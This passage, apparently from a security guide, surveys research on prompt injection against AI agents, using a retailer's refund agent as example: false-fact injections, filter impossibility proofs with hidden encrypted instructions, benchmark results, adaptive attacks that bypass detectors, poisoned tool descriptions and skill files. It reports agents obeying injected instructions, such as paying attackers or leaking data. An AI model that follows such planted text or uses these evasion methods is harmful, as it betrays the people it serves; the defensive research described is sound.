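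The false information can be a single value, such as an account number. *SPA* (2026), a paper on securing agents that keep information between tasks, describes an agent that follows the user's intended steps, each of which looks right, but sends a payment to a bank account the attacker chose.

Zhang and colleagues tested how the form of the planted text affects its success. They kept the task, attacker and harmful result the same and changed which of the agent's beliefs the text targeted. For the $1,074.99 refund, they wrote one version as a direct instruction to pay that sum and another as a made-up policy of adding repair costs to refunds. In other versions, they warned that a smaller refund would trigger a chargeback, claimed that the system couldn't process a lower amount, reinterpreted the $899.99 in the record, or gave $1,074.99 as the authorised total.

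With no defence, plain instructions succeeded in 15.0% of runs across 90 cases and five models, and false statements about the current situation succeeded in 18.6%. A defence that detects and removes suspicious text cut the success rate to 2.4% for plain instructions, but only to 12.1% for false statements. In tests on two of the models, the defence completely removed 78% to 85% of the plain instructions but only 26% to 34% of the texts that misstated the situation or misinterpreted what the agent had observed.

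These cases are easier for a defender than the cracked kettle, because each includes a record or procedure that settles the question. The retailer has no record of the kettle's condition on arrival. If the customer is the accepted source on that, Zhang and colleagues would classify a false answer as misinformation, not prompt injection. They add that detecting misinformation ordinarily takes independent evidence. Here, that means a photograph or the returned kettle, because further analysis of the e-mail cannot show whether the kettle arrived cracked.

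False claims also fail in some settings. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites an experiment by Thornton in which planted comments claimed that code had already passed an audit. The comments did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-review models, possibly because the models could examine the code itself, whereas the refund agent cannot examine the kettle.

### The cost of looking for hidden instructions

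However powerful a filter is, it cannot use a fact that is missing from the text. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a computational limit that applies even when the harmful instruction is in the text. The proof covers prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect, have no access to its internals during use and must accept ordinary prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a method of writing harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones.

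The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create such a puzzle quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computation to solve it. In the version Ball and colleagues use, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. The answer is r^(2^t) mod n. The creator can take a shortcut because they know the primes. Ball and colleagues assume that nobody else has a shortcut and that extra processors don't speed up the work.

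The attacker uses the answer to a puzzle as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in an ordinary-looking prompt. A text generator normally makes many random choices between plausible next words. The attacker replaces those choices with the hidden material, which looks just as random. The model in the proof recovers the choices from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and carries it out. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, so it cannot detect that the prompt contains a hidden instruction.

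Ball and colleagues extend the result to stronger filters by letting the model cooperate with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, the proof needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. If the attacker uses the model's public key instead, the proof needs public-key encryption. In both settings, the result covers every filter that runs in polynomial time, including those slower than the model.

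They also prove a limit on output filters, again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. For any model, they construct a second one whose outputs a "harmfulness oracle" classifies as harmful but no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's. The oracle represents the real-world consequences of an output, which neither the model nor the filter can look up in advance.

The theorems show that such models can exist, but not that the retailer's model is one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model they construct may behave in a contrived way. Their model runs a decoding routine that an ordinary model has no reason to contain. The proof also gives no estimate of how often a filter would miss an unencrypted attack, such as a customer writing "ignore the refund policy". The proof would still hold if a filter caught almost every ordinary attack.

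Ball and colleagues also note that output filtering is trivial where harm is easy to determine. For example, the payment system needs only one comparison to check whether a refund exceeds $500. The theorem concerns outputs whose harm is hard to assess, such as a long business plan that quietly excludes certain clients.

A more practical version of the problem arises when a guardrail is weaker than the model it protects. An instruction may get through if it is written in an unusual encoding that the model can read but a small classifier cannot. The retailer can reject encoded text or pay for a stronger classifier, and the proof does not rule out either measure as useful.

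Another impossibility result has less bearing on guardrails. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies defences that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. Its main theorem assumes that similar prompts get similar rewrites and that safe prompts stay unchanged. Prompts exactly on the border of the safe region must then stay unchanged too, because safe prompts lie arbitrarily close to them. Bhatt and colleagues state that the theorem does not cover classifiers that reject inputs, so it does not apply to a guardrail that blocks a customer's e-mail.

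### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the retailer's guardrail checks 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are malicious. It flags 99% of the malicious inputs and 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Passed | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

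Fewer than one in a hundred flagged messages is an attack. If an employee spends two minutes reviewing each one, the retailer pays for about 337 hours of work to find 99 attacks. If the guardrail blocks every flagged message without review, almost 10,000 harmless messages go unanswered.

Better detection would hardly help, because even a perfect detection rate would add only one true alarm. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. At the 0.4% that Anthropic reported for its two-stage action classifier, the retailer would still get about 4,000 false alarms. That rate comes from tool calls, however, and may not apply to incoming e-mail.

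The share of alarms that are false also depends on how common attacks are. If 10,000 of the million inputs were malicious, the same detector would produce 9,900 true alarms and 9,900 false ones. A test set in which half the inputs are attacks therefore makes a detector's alarms look far more reliable than they would be in the retailer's mailbox. The retailer can reduce the harm from false alarms by responding mildly to flagged e-mails, for instance by asking for a photograph of the kettle.

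### Repeated attempts

The detector in this example misses 1% of attacks. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Real attempts may not be independent, so the formula can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. If a classifier always gives the same text the same score, sending 100 copies of one e-mail is no more likely to succeed than sending one. The formula understates the chance for an attacker who learns from failures. If each of the first 20 attempts has a 1% chance of passing, and what the attacker learns raises this to 5% for the remaining 80, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 99%.

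However, attackers take time to learn, and they leave traces as they do. David C expects that they will usually have to refine their attacks, and he advises organisations to watch for failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. A retailer that acts on these signs can stop the attacker well before the hundredth attempt.

If the retailer blocks an account after its first flagged message, an attacker with one account has a 1% chance of getting a message through before the block. If the retailer waits for three flagged messages, the chance is about 3%. To get back to 63%, the attacker needs 100 accounts under the stricter rule and about 34 under the looser one. The protection therefore depends on how well the retailer can recognise the same attacker again. An attacker can get a new e-mail address for free, but setting up a new customer account with a paid order and a delivery address takes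 money and effort.

False alarms limit how strict the rule can be. If each harmless message in the table came from a different customer, blocking customers at their first flag would wrongly block 9,999 of them. If the rule instead requires three flags and errors are independent, a customer who writes three harmless messages has a one-in-a-million chance of being blocked. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a customer whose writing style triggers the detector once will probably trigger it again.

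### How an imperfect filter raises costs

A filter that an attacker can eventually beat may still make the attack unprofitable. If each account gets one attempt with a 1% chance of success, the attacker needs 100 accounts on average to get one message through. At $2 an account, and assuming the agent always complies, the attacker spends an average of $200 to get the first undeserved $80 refund, compared with $2 without the filter.

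The advantage shrinks if the attacker can reuse the wording that worked. Three further refunds with the same e-mail would bring in $240 for another $6 in accounts, making the attack profitable overall. The filter is therefore worth more to a retailer that notices the first bad refund and updates its defences quickly. OpenAI relies on a similar process for its own agents. It considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025), but is optimistic that a cycle of detecting attacks and responding rapidly can significantly reduce the risk over time (The Decoder).

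David C also supports techniques that make injection harder, such as marking external text as data. He is more sceptical of filters that block known phrases, because attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He also warns buyers about products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. A phrase filter may still deter people who copy an attack from the internet and give up when it fails.

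A filter makes a false-fact attack almost no harder. The customer who lies about the kettle writes an ordinary e-mail, which is likely to pass the first time. OpenAI compares an agent to a human customer-service worker, whom some customers will inevitably mislead. Employers limit the refunds such a worker can give, and OpenAI recommends similar fixed limits for agents, to limit the damage from a successful lie. David C adds that if a system cannot tolerate the risk that remains after such measures, it may not be a good use for a language model.

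## Experiments with injected instructions

Researchers test guardrails by planting instructions in material that an agent reads and counting how often the agent carries them out. Many guardrails do well against a fixed set of attacks, but most do far worse when the attacker can revise failed messages. Researchers also measure how much legitimate work a guardrail blocks, and some detectors block about half.

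### How AgentDojo scores agents and attackers

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test environment that most of these experiments use. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack chat service, a travel agency and a bank. The agent receives a user's task, such as paying a bill described in a file, and the tools to do it. The attacker has placed an instruction to do something else, such as send money to the attacker's account, in the data the agent will read.

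AgentDojo pairs every user task in an environment with every attacker goal there. The banking environment has 16 tasks and 9 goals, which makes 144 test cases. The first version had 97 tasks and 629 test cases in all, and later versions have more than 900 cases.

Two short programs score each case. One checks the agent's answer and the state of the environment before and after the run to decide whether the agent finished the user's task. The other checks whether the attacker's goal was met, for instance whether the money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues preferred fixed checks to a language model judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. AgentDojo also gives each attacker goal to the agent as an ordinary user task, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. If the agent can't complete the task when the user asks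 for it, a failed attack isn't evidence of good security.

The checks produce three rates. For the refund agent, these would be the share of cases it handles correctly without an attack, the share it handles correctly during an attack, and the share in which the attacker gets the money. A guardrail that blocked every e-mail would achieve a perfect third rate of zero, but the first rate would also be zero.

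In the original tests, the models completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and adding a separate detector reduced this to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, because weaker ones often accepted the injected instruction but failed to carry it out.

### Guardrails against fixed attacks

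In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compared guardrails on AgentDojo and three other benchmarks. They also tested two "firewalls" of their own, each a language model with a fixed prompt. The Minimizer removes unnecessary private data from a tool call before it runs. The Sanitizer rewrites each tool response to remove suspected instructions before the agent reads it. If a customer tells the refund agent to ignore the refund policy, the Sanitizer should delete that instruction but keep the order number and the complaint about the kettle.

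The table gives results for an agent that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, using one standard attack across 949 AgentDojo cases.

| Guardrail | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Injection detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text as data | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
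| Minimizer | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

The detector stopped most of the attacks but halved the number of legitimate tasks the agent completed. The loss was worse on τ-bench, a test built around longer conversations with users. The detector stopped every attack there, but the share of tasks the agent completed when no attack was present fell from 51.7% to 6.9%. The Sanitizer also stopped every τ-bench attack, and the agent completed 59.1% of tasks with it.

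Turning on the Sanitizer reduced the share of AgentDojo tasks the agent completed by about nine percentage points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks that the agent repeatedly failed with the Sanitizer on. They attributed two of the failures to information the Sanitizer had removed and seven to the agent's own mistakes.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in the benchmarks. Some AgentDojo injections overwrite information that the task requires, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so the agent fails even if it ignores the attack. Some checks are too strict. For example, one requires the recipient's inbox to contain exactly one new message, so an agent fails if it sends the right message and an extra one. After they corrected such cases, an undefended agent's completion rate under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%.

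The faults in Agent Security Bench were more serious. It adds the attacker's tools to the agent's list even when the agent has not selected them, then counts any use of those tools as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%, so most of the original rate came from the design of the test. An agent could also get full marks for usefulness by calling every tool it had. A third benchmark, InjecAgent, doesn't measure usefulness at all, so readers can't tell from its results whether a guardrail is good or just blocks everything. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using Agent Security Bench or InjecAgent for future security evaluations, and recommend a corrected AgentDojo with stronger attacks.

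### Checking what caused an action

A sanitizer that rewrites every tool response slows every case, though nearly all cases involve no attack. In *CausalArmor* (2026), Kim, Parmar and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, propose rewriting only the text that seems to have caused a risky action.

CausalArmor steps in when the agent proposes an action that could do harm, such as a payment. A smaller model estimates how much less likely the action would be without the user's request, and then without each piece of outside text. The influence of a piece X on an action Y is

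log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

where C is the whole context and P is the estimated probability of the action. CausalArmor divides this by the length of the action in tokens. If a piece of outside text has more influence than the user's request, a language model rewrites that text, and the agent proposes a new action.

CausalArmor also hides any reasoning that the agent wrote after reading the suspicious text. In one test case, a fake notice said that the agent had to make a payment before it could open a file. The agent had already written that it needed to pay, and it still paid after the rewriting had removed the instruction. On average, attacks succeeded in 1.75% of cases without the hiding step and 0.29% with it.

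Kim and colleagues compared several guardrails on AgentDojo. These are the results for an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with AgentDojo's standard attack.

| Guardrail | Tasks completed without attack | Attacks that succeeded | Time per task without attack, relative to no guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 5.1% | 1.00 |
| Protect AI's detector | 58.8% | 1.1% | 1.04 |
| PIGuard, another detector | 65.0% | 0.6% | 1.06 |
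| PromptArmor, a model that finds and removes injections | 77.3% | 0.1% | 1.78 |
| CausalArmor | 86.6% | 0.1% | 1.22 |

Suppose the rates in the first row applied to the earlier example of a million e-mails, 100 of them malicious. Without a guardrail, the agent would carry out about five of the malicious instructions. Protect AI's detector would prevent about four of those five, but the agent would fail on roughly 340,000 more honest e-mails. CausalArmor would prevent nearly all five, with about 62,000 more failures on honest e-mails. These estimates are uncertain because AgentDojo's tasks are not refunds and CausalArmor's shortfall is only six tasks out of 97, some of which may be chance. Still, even a small loss of usefulness applies across all the honest e-mails, while a guardrail helps only with the few malicious ones that the model would have obeyed.

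With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, the standard attack succeeded in 32.5% of cases when there was no guardrail. CausalArmor cut this to 0.6%, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than before. A retailer that uses a weaker model to save money may therefore need a guardrail more.

CausalArmor might not suit the refund agent. The employee only asks the agent to work through the day's e-mails, and the customer supplies the order number and the reason for the refund. A customer's honest e-mail could easily have more influence on the refund than the employee's request, so CausalArmor might rewrite a large share of the mail. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that if CausalArmor flags many steps, the delay approaches that of sanitizing everything.

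### Defences that left agents no safer

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, got much worse results from simple defences. They tested nine open models, all fairly small, on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They ran each of the 144 cases with four styles of attack, for 576 runs per model. They counted an agent as hijacked if the injected text made it call the tool the attacker wanted. Without a defence, this happened in 82% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

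The reported results cover six defences on three of the models: a warning in the prompt, repeating the user's request after the outside text, paraphrasing the outside text, Spotlighting, a keyword filter, and a second model as judge. Every defence raised the hijack rate on Qwen3-14B, from 81.9% to between 83.0% and 88.7%, and on Qwen2.5-14B, from 97.4% to between 98.4% and 100%. On Mistral-7B, the rate stayed above 99% with or without a defence.

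Zhu and colleagues suggest that hijackings increased because the defences distract the agent. Some of the increases are too small to support any explanation. Repeating the user's request added only six hijacked runs out of 576 on Qwen3-14B, which could easily be chance. But Spotlighting added 39, and the keyword filter, the warning and paraphrasing each added at least 25. It is safer to conclude that none of the six defences protected these models, and that several probably made Qwen3-14B more vulnerable. The comparison covers only hijack rates, so it doesn't show whether the defences also reduced useful work.

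Repeating the user's request halved the attack success rate on GPT-4o in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests. But a retailer can't assume that a defence that worked on another model will work on its own agent.

Zhu and colleagues had more success with a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity just after a tool response arrives. They trained it on normal and hijacked runs. On Qwen3-8B, it caught 97.4% of hijacked cases with a false-alarm rate of 5%. They trained and tested it on the same four attack styles, so the test didn't measure how well it handles new ones. A retailer that rents its model usually can't read that activity, and a 5% false-alarm rate is too high when attacks are rare.

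### INFUSE and agents with command-line access

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) tested agents with much broader powers than a refund agent has. Each agent works at a command line in an isolated environment, where it can edit files, install software and contact other machines. The test set has 40 tasks, such as fixing errors and deploying applications, and 56 attack scenarios. An attacker might, for example, put a comment in a script that tells the agent to upload a private key.

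The 19 models went through 26,220 attacked runs without a defence. A language model that reviewed the runs judged 19.6% of attacks successful on average, while fixed checks counted 15.4%. The first figure may be too low, because the reviewing model tended to miss successful attacks when Nguyen and colleagues compared it with human reviewers.

The rates differed between reviewing models: 8.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 26.3% for GPT-5 and 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but a spending limit cut its runs short, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against treating this figure as evidence of robustness.

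No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of attacked runs. GPT-5 often treated an injected instruction as a legitimate step towards the user's goal and carried it out alongside the requested work. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. If a retailer's refund agent behaved this way, the retailer would find all the day's e-mails answered and have no obvious reason to suspect that one customer had received someone else's order details.

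To test the defences, Nguyen and colleagues chose 20 attacks and up to ten tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable, then ran five models on them. The average rates were as follows.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 58.2% |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 44.0% |
| Qwen Guard, a safety classifier | 43.8% |
| Paraphrasing outside text | 41.9% |
| Labels around outside text that state its origin | 25.7% |
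| Explicit instructions to ignore injections | 14.3% |

The two classifiers did poorly partly because their makers designed them to detect harmful content in conversations, and an instruction to copy a file to another server contains nothing offensive. These results give a retailer little reason to assume that such a classifier on its chatbot will also protect an agent.

Explicit instructions were the most effective defence here, although a similar warning did not protect the models in Zhu and colleagues' tests. Both experiments included Qwen2.5-14B. Labels around outside text reduced attacks on it in INFUSE, while Spotlighting, a related technique, slightly increased them in the banking tests. The tasks, attacks and exact wording of the defences all differed, and any of these could explain the conflicting results.

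The explicit instructions affected task completion just as unevenly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's completion rate rose by 42.4 percentage points, while Gemma 3 12B's fell by 16.9 points.

The harness also affects the results. Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, with the same models. Only 102 (22%) succeeded again. Some of the drop may be due to selection, because an attack that worked once might fail on a second try even in the original harness. But the result is still a reason not to apply a model's published attack success rate directly to an agent with a different harness.

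### When the attacker adapts

All the attacks described so far were fixed in advance. Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that a defence against any particular attack is easy to build, and they designed AgentDojo so that other researchers could add new attacks.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their own Sanitizer on AgentDojo's Slack tasks. They started with a known attack and, where it failed, tried seven new templates that disguise the instruction as routine information. If those also failed, a language model given information about the defence revised the message up to ten times, with feedback on each attempt.

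| Guardrail | Known attack | After new templates | After repeated revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 30.0% |

PromptArmor failed mostly at the second stage, where new wording was enough to get messages past it, without any revision in response to feedback. The Sanitizer held up better, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe the successes against it as limited. Yet almost a third of the attacks succeeded against it, despite its perfect score in the standard test. That would be a serious weakness for a refund agent with no other protection.

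Kim and colleagues tested an adaptive attacker on 115 tasks for an online shop's customer-service agent, a setting close to the refund case. The attacker, another language model, could read the conversation between customer and agent and change the shop's product data in response. Without a guardrail, attacks on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 88.9% of the time, although the same model had resisted about 95% of AgentDojo's standard attacks. The tasks differed, and this attacker was unusually powerful because it could even delete information the agent needed.

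CausalArmor reduced the rate to 3.7% and PIGuard to 5.6%. Without an attack, the agent completed 73.6% of tasks with neither guardrail, 71.0% with CausalArmor and 55.1% with PIGuard. CausalArmor did well, but the attacker adapted to the conversation, not to the guardrail's measurements. Kim and colleagues warn that someone who knew which small model CausalArmor uses could tune a message to evade it. They advise organisations to keep the choice of model secret and to combine CausalArmor with narrow permissions, user confirmation for risky actions and monitoring.

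### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest adaptive test, carried out by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Some of these defences protect against indirect injection, and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content from the model.

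In the researchers' automated attacks, a program proposes a message, measures how close it comes to the attacker's goal, and uses the result to choose the next one. The researchers set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. They checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring.

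Three of the defences change the prompt. Two of them, Spotlighting and repeating the user's request, had kept attack success rates as low as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. The third, which is meant to stop jailbreaks, failed in up to 98% of cases.

Another three defences train the model to resist attacks. Against one of them, MetaSecAlign, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while new attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The other two defences failed every time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed collection of attacks doesn't prepare a model for new ones.

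Four of the defences were detectors that an organisation might buy or download. The attack program received each detector's verdict and confidence score. It succeeded in more than 90% of cases against Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and in 71% against PIGuard. Many successful messages didn't look harmful and contained no obvious attempt to override the user. A detector strict enough to catch them would also flag many innocent messages, as the theory of overlapping inputs predicts.

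The last two defences depend on a secret. DataSentinel checks whether a model given the incoming text still follows an instruction to repeat a hidden key. Nasr and colleagues found text that passed this check but still redirected the main model to the attacker's task, with over 80% accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON treats the outside text as the cause. Attackers succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing how MELON works and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

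The attackers in these experiments had help that a dishonest customer wouldn't have. The retailer doesn't send customers its detector's confidence score, and a refund agent that gets hundreds of strange e-mails from one address should attract attention. This limits what we can conclude about a particular retailer from the automated results. But if the retailer uses a public detector, an attacker can test messages on it in private. Kim and colleagues, for example, downloaded both Protect AI's detector and PIGuard from a public site. An attacker who does the same can send only messages that pass the detector, although they still have to find one that the retailer's agent will obey.

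### Human attackers and public competitions

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences. The participants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on repeating the user's request and 69 on MELON. They produced 123 against the detectors, even under the strictest setting.

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while at least one human participant succeeded in every scenario. The participants had only limited information and feedback, which weakens the objection that adaptive attacks need privileged access. Their 100% success rate is for the group and doesn't describe the average participant, but it is a reasonable guide to the risk for a company that thousands of strangers can e-mail, especially if those who succeed share the wording of their attacks.

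*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian and colleagues, describes a larger public competition that followed in 2026. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it covered 13 models in 41 realistic scenarios, and participants produced more than 8,000 successful attacks. Every model failed at least once, including leading systems with their deployed defences in place. Judging how hard the attacks were to find would also require the number of failed attempts.

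Competitions have an advantage over automated tests because people try approaches that no program has been set up to search for. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human testers which defences a system has. A retailer that hides its guardrail from its own testers learns less about it, and an outsider may discover the details anyway.

### The case for guardrails

Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but they still consider detectors a useful part of a larger defence. Detectors are relatively easy to install, and they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

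The first advantage of guardrails is that a retailer can add them to a rented model, which it cannot retrain. It can put a classifier or a sanitizer between the model and the customer's e-mail. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' Sanitizer used the same prompt for every model and benchmark. When a new kind of message appears, the retailer can update the guardrail without changing the rest of the agent. If the agent runs on a supplier's platform, the supplier can update the guardrail for all its customers at once.

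Guardrails also reduce the harm from copied attacks, which is worthwhile even if an expert could still get through. The Sanitizer stopped all the standard attacks on GPT-4o, more than half of which had succeeded without it.

A guardrail may also catch a recognisable injected instruction when a fixed rule would allow the resulting action, such as issuing a refund below the spending limit or including another customer's address in a reply.

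Finally, a flagged message can alert the retailer's security staff, who can look for similar e-mails, check what the agent did with them and block the sender. Most of the experiments don't account for this benefit. In Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks, a message that succeeds after hundreds of failures counts the same as one that succeeds immediately, though the failures could have exposed a real attacker.

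The strongest objection is that detectors stop agents from doing useful work. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, they prevented Gemini 3 Pro from completing about a third of the tasks it could otherwise do. A retailer could lose less work by rewriting flagged e-mails instead of blocking them. CausalArmor's results suggest that a selective response can preserve most of the useful work, at least on AgentDojo's tasks.

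### Why high detection rates and high bypass rates can both be correct

A vendor may report that its detector catches 99% of attacks while researchers report bypassing it 95% of the time. Both figures can be correct because the vendor usually measures the share of messages in a test collection that its detector catches, while the researchers measure the share of goals an attacker eventually achieves, using as many messages as needed.

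Repeated attempts alone can explain the gap. If a detector catches 99% of malicious messages and the agent obeys the rest, an attacker who can make 300 independent attempts at an undeserved refund has about a 95% chance of getting it.

Test messages also differ from those an adaptive attacker would send. Vendors and researchers often build test collections from attacks that people have already used, and detectors learn from similar collections. An adaptive attacker looks for messages that such a detector misses. In Kim and colleagues' tests with Gemini 3 Pro, PIGuard let fewer than 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeed, but 5.6% of attacks tailored to the conversation. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to the detector itself and reached a 71% success rate. The agents and tasks varied, so the three figures are not exactly comparable, but the increase is in the expected direction.

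Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported that a guardrail called the Sanitizer caught 99.5% of the injections in the AgentDojo benchmark without a false alarm, but that 30% of attacks succeeded once the attacker could revise them. The first figure is relevant to a retailer worried about copied attack messages, while the second is more relevant if a successful attacker could take a large sum or a customer database.

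The rates AI developers publish for their own models require the same care. Nasr and colleagues list evaluations by xAI and Meta's Llama team among those that reuse fixed sets of known attack prompts. To use a developer's figure, a retailer has to know how many attempts the attacker had, whether the attacker could adapt, and which safeguards were on. If the developer tested its own finished product, the result may depend on guardrails that don't come with the rented model.

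A newer model is not necessarily safer either. In INFUSE, attacks succeeded about twice as often against GPT-5 as against its successor, GPT-5.4, but the small GPT-5 Nano had a lower rate than both. None of the experiments described here included a model released in autumn 2026, so a retailer that moves its refund agent to one of those models would have to measure the attack success rate again, with its own harness and guardrails in place.

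## Experiments with tools, memory and chains of permitted actions

Developers build most guardrails to catch harmful text in a message or a document. But an attacker can also reach the refund agent through its tool descriptions, its notes from earlier cases or messages from other agents. Guardrails often miss these attacks because they don't check those sources, so adding checks there can help. Other attacks consist of steps that are each acceptable alone, such as a long series of small refunds. A guardrail that checks every step can still miss these attacks because the harm comes from the total or the combination.

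The way guardrails are trained adds to both problems. According to *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), most guard models are trained on unsafe messages and perform poorly on agents' action histories. The paper separates harmful content, which appears directly in a request or action, from unsafe tool use, where an action doesn't fit the tool, the agent's authority or the source of the instruction. For example, an $80 refund to the wrong account is unsafe tool use even though it contains no harmful words.

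### Poisoned tool descriptions

Suppose the retailer connects its refund agent to a courier's MCP server so that the agent can track returned parcels. The harness puts the tracking tool's description into the context before the agent reads any e-mail. If someone adds a false rule about refunds to that description, the agent may follow the rule the next time it uses the payment tool, even if it never calls the tracking tool. Security researchers call this tool poisoning.

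Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested tool poisoning in *MCPTox*, using 353 tools from 45 real MCP servers. In each of 1,348 cases, they added a poisoned tool to the agent's list, gave the agent an ordinary request and recorded the tool calls it proposed. They counted an attack as successful if the agent proposed using a legitimate tool to carry out the harmful action, so the success rates measure proposed rather than completed actions.

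| What the false rule does | Example with the refund agent | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changes a detail of the requested action | The agent pays the right refund into the wrong account | 46.7% |
| Adds an action when the user asks for the poisoned tool's function | An employee asks where a parcel is, and the agent opens a confidential file first | 36.7% |
| Adds an action when the user asks for something related | The agent copies out the customer's record before every refund | 26.7% |

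The average over 20 model settings was 36.5%, and the highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. Their reasoning tests support this, since turning reasoning on raised the rate by 22 to 35 percentage points in four sizes of the Qwen3 model. The effect of size was less consistent, as the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 had a lower rate than the 8-billion one with reasoning on.

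A filter for suspicious phrases would be of little use here, because attacks succeed almost as often without them. When Wang and colleagues added classic wording that tells a model to disregard its other instructions, the average success rate rose by only 2.0 to 2.6 points.

Tests of ordinary indirect injection don't measure this risk either. Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, which plants instructions in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions instead. On Qwen3-8B with reasoning, the moved texts succeeded 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for texts written for that position. They suggest that the InjecAgent texts name an action without a condition for taking it, so the model treats them as one more description in a long list. A retailer whose agent resists hostile e-mails therefore still knows little about how the agent would handle a hostile tool description.

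The models rarely recognised the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. Most of the unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned tool's description. In 18.9% of the failures, the model called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues don't count this as a success because it is less stealthy, but a retailer's agent would still be sending requests to a hostile tool.

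To catch the attack early, a guardrail has to check the tool list when the harness loads it. Microsoft's Foundry can scan at four points, but none of them covers that list. A guardrail on proposed tool calls could still catch the attack later, but it needs a record of which account should receive the refund. *MCPSecBench* (2025) divides protections for MCP into those that examine a server before use and those that work during use. If the courier changes a tool description a month later, a scan before use won't detect it unless the harness repeats the scan after every change.

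### Poisoned skill files

A skill is a reusable file that tells an agent how to do a particular kind of job, often with scripts for it to run. The retailer might download one for handling damage claims. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a skill already consists of instructions, so a malicious addition looks much like the rest of the file. A detector that searches for instructions would flag every skill or none.

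Their defence, also called ClawGuard, compares the agent's actions with the user's task instead. Before the agent uses any outside tool, ClawGuard derives a list of permitted tools, files and network destinations from the user's request and asks the user to confirm it. It then checks each tool call against the list and refers unclear ones to the user. A language model also reviews each skill before its first use, and again if its file changes.

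Zhao and colleagues report how many attacks failed. The table turns this round to give the share that succeeded, averaged over five models.

| Test | No defence | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|
| SkillInject (skill files) | 43.3% | 13.3% |
| MCPTox (tool descriptions) | 37.9% | 10.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench (MCP attacks) | 24.1% | 5.8% |

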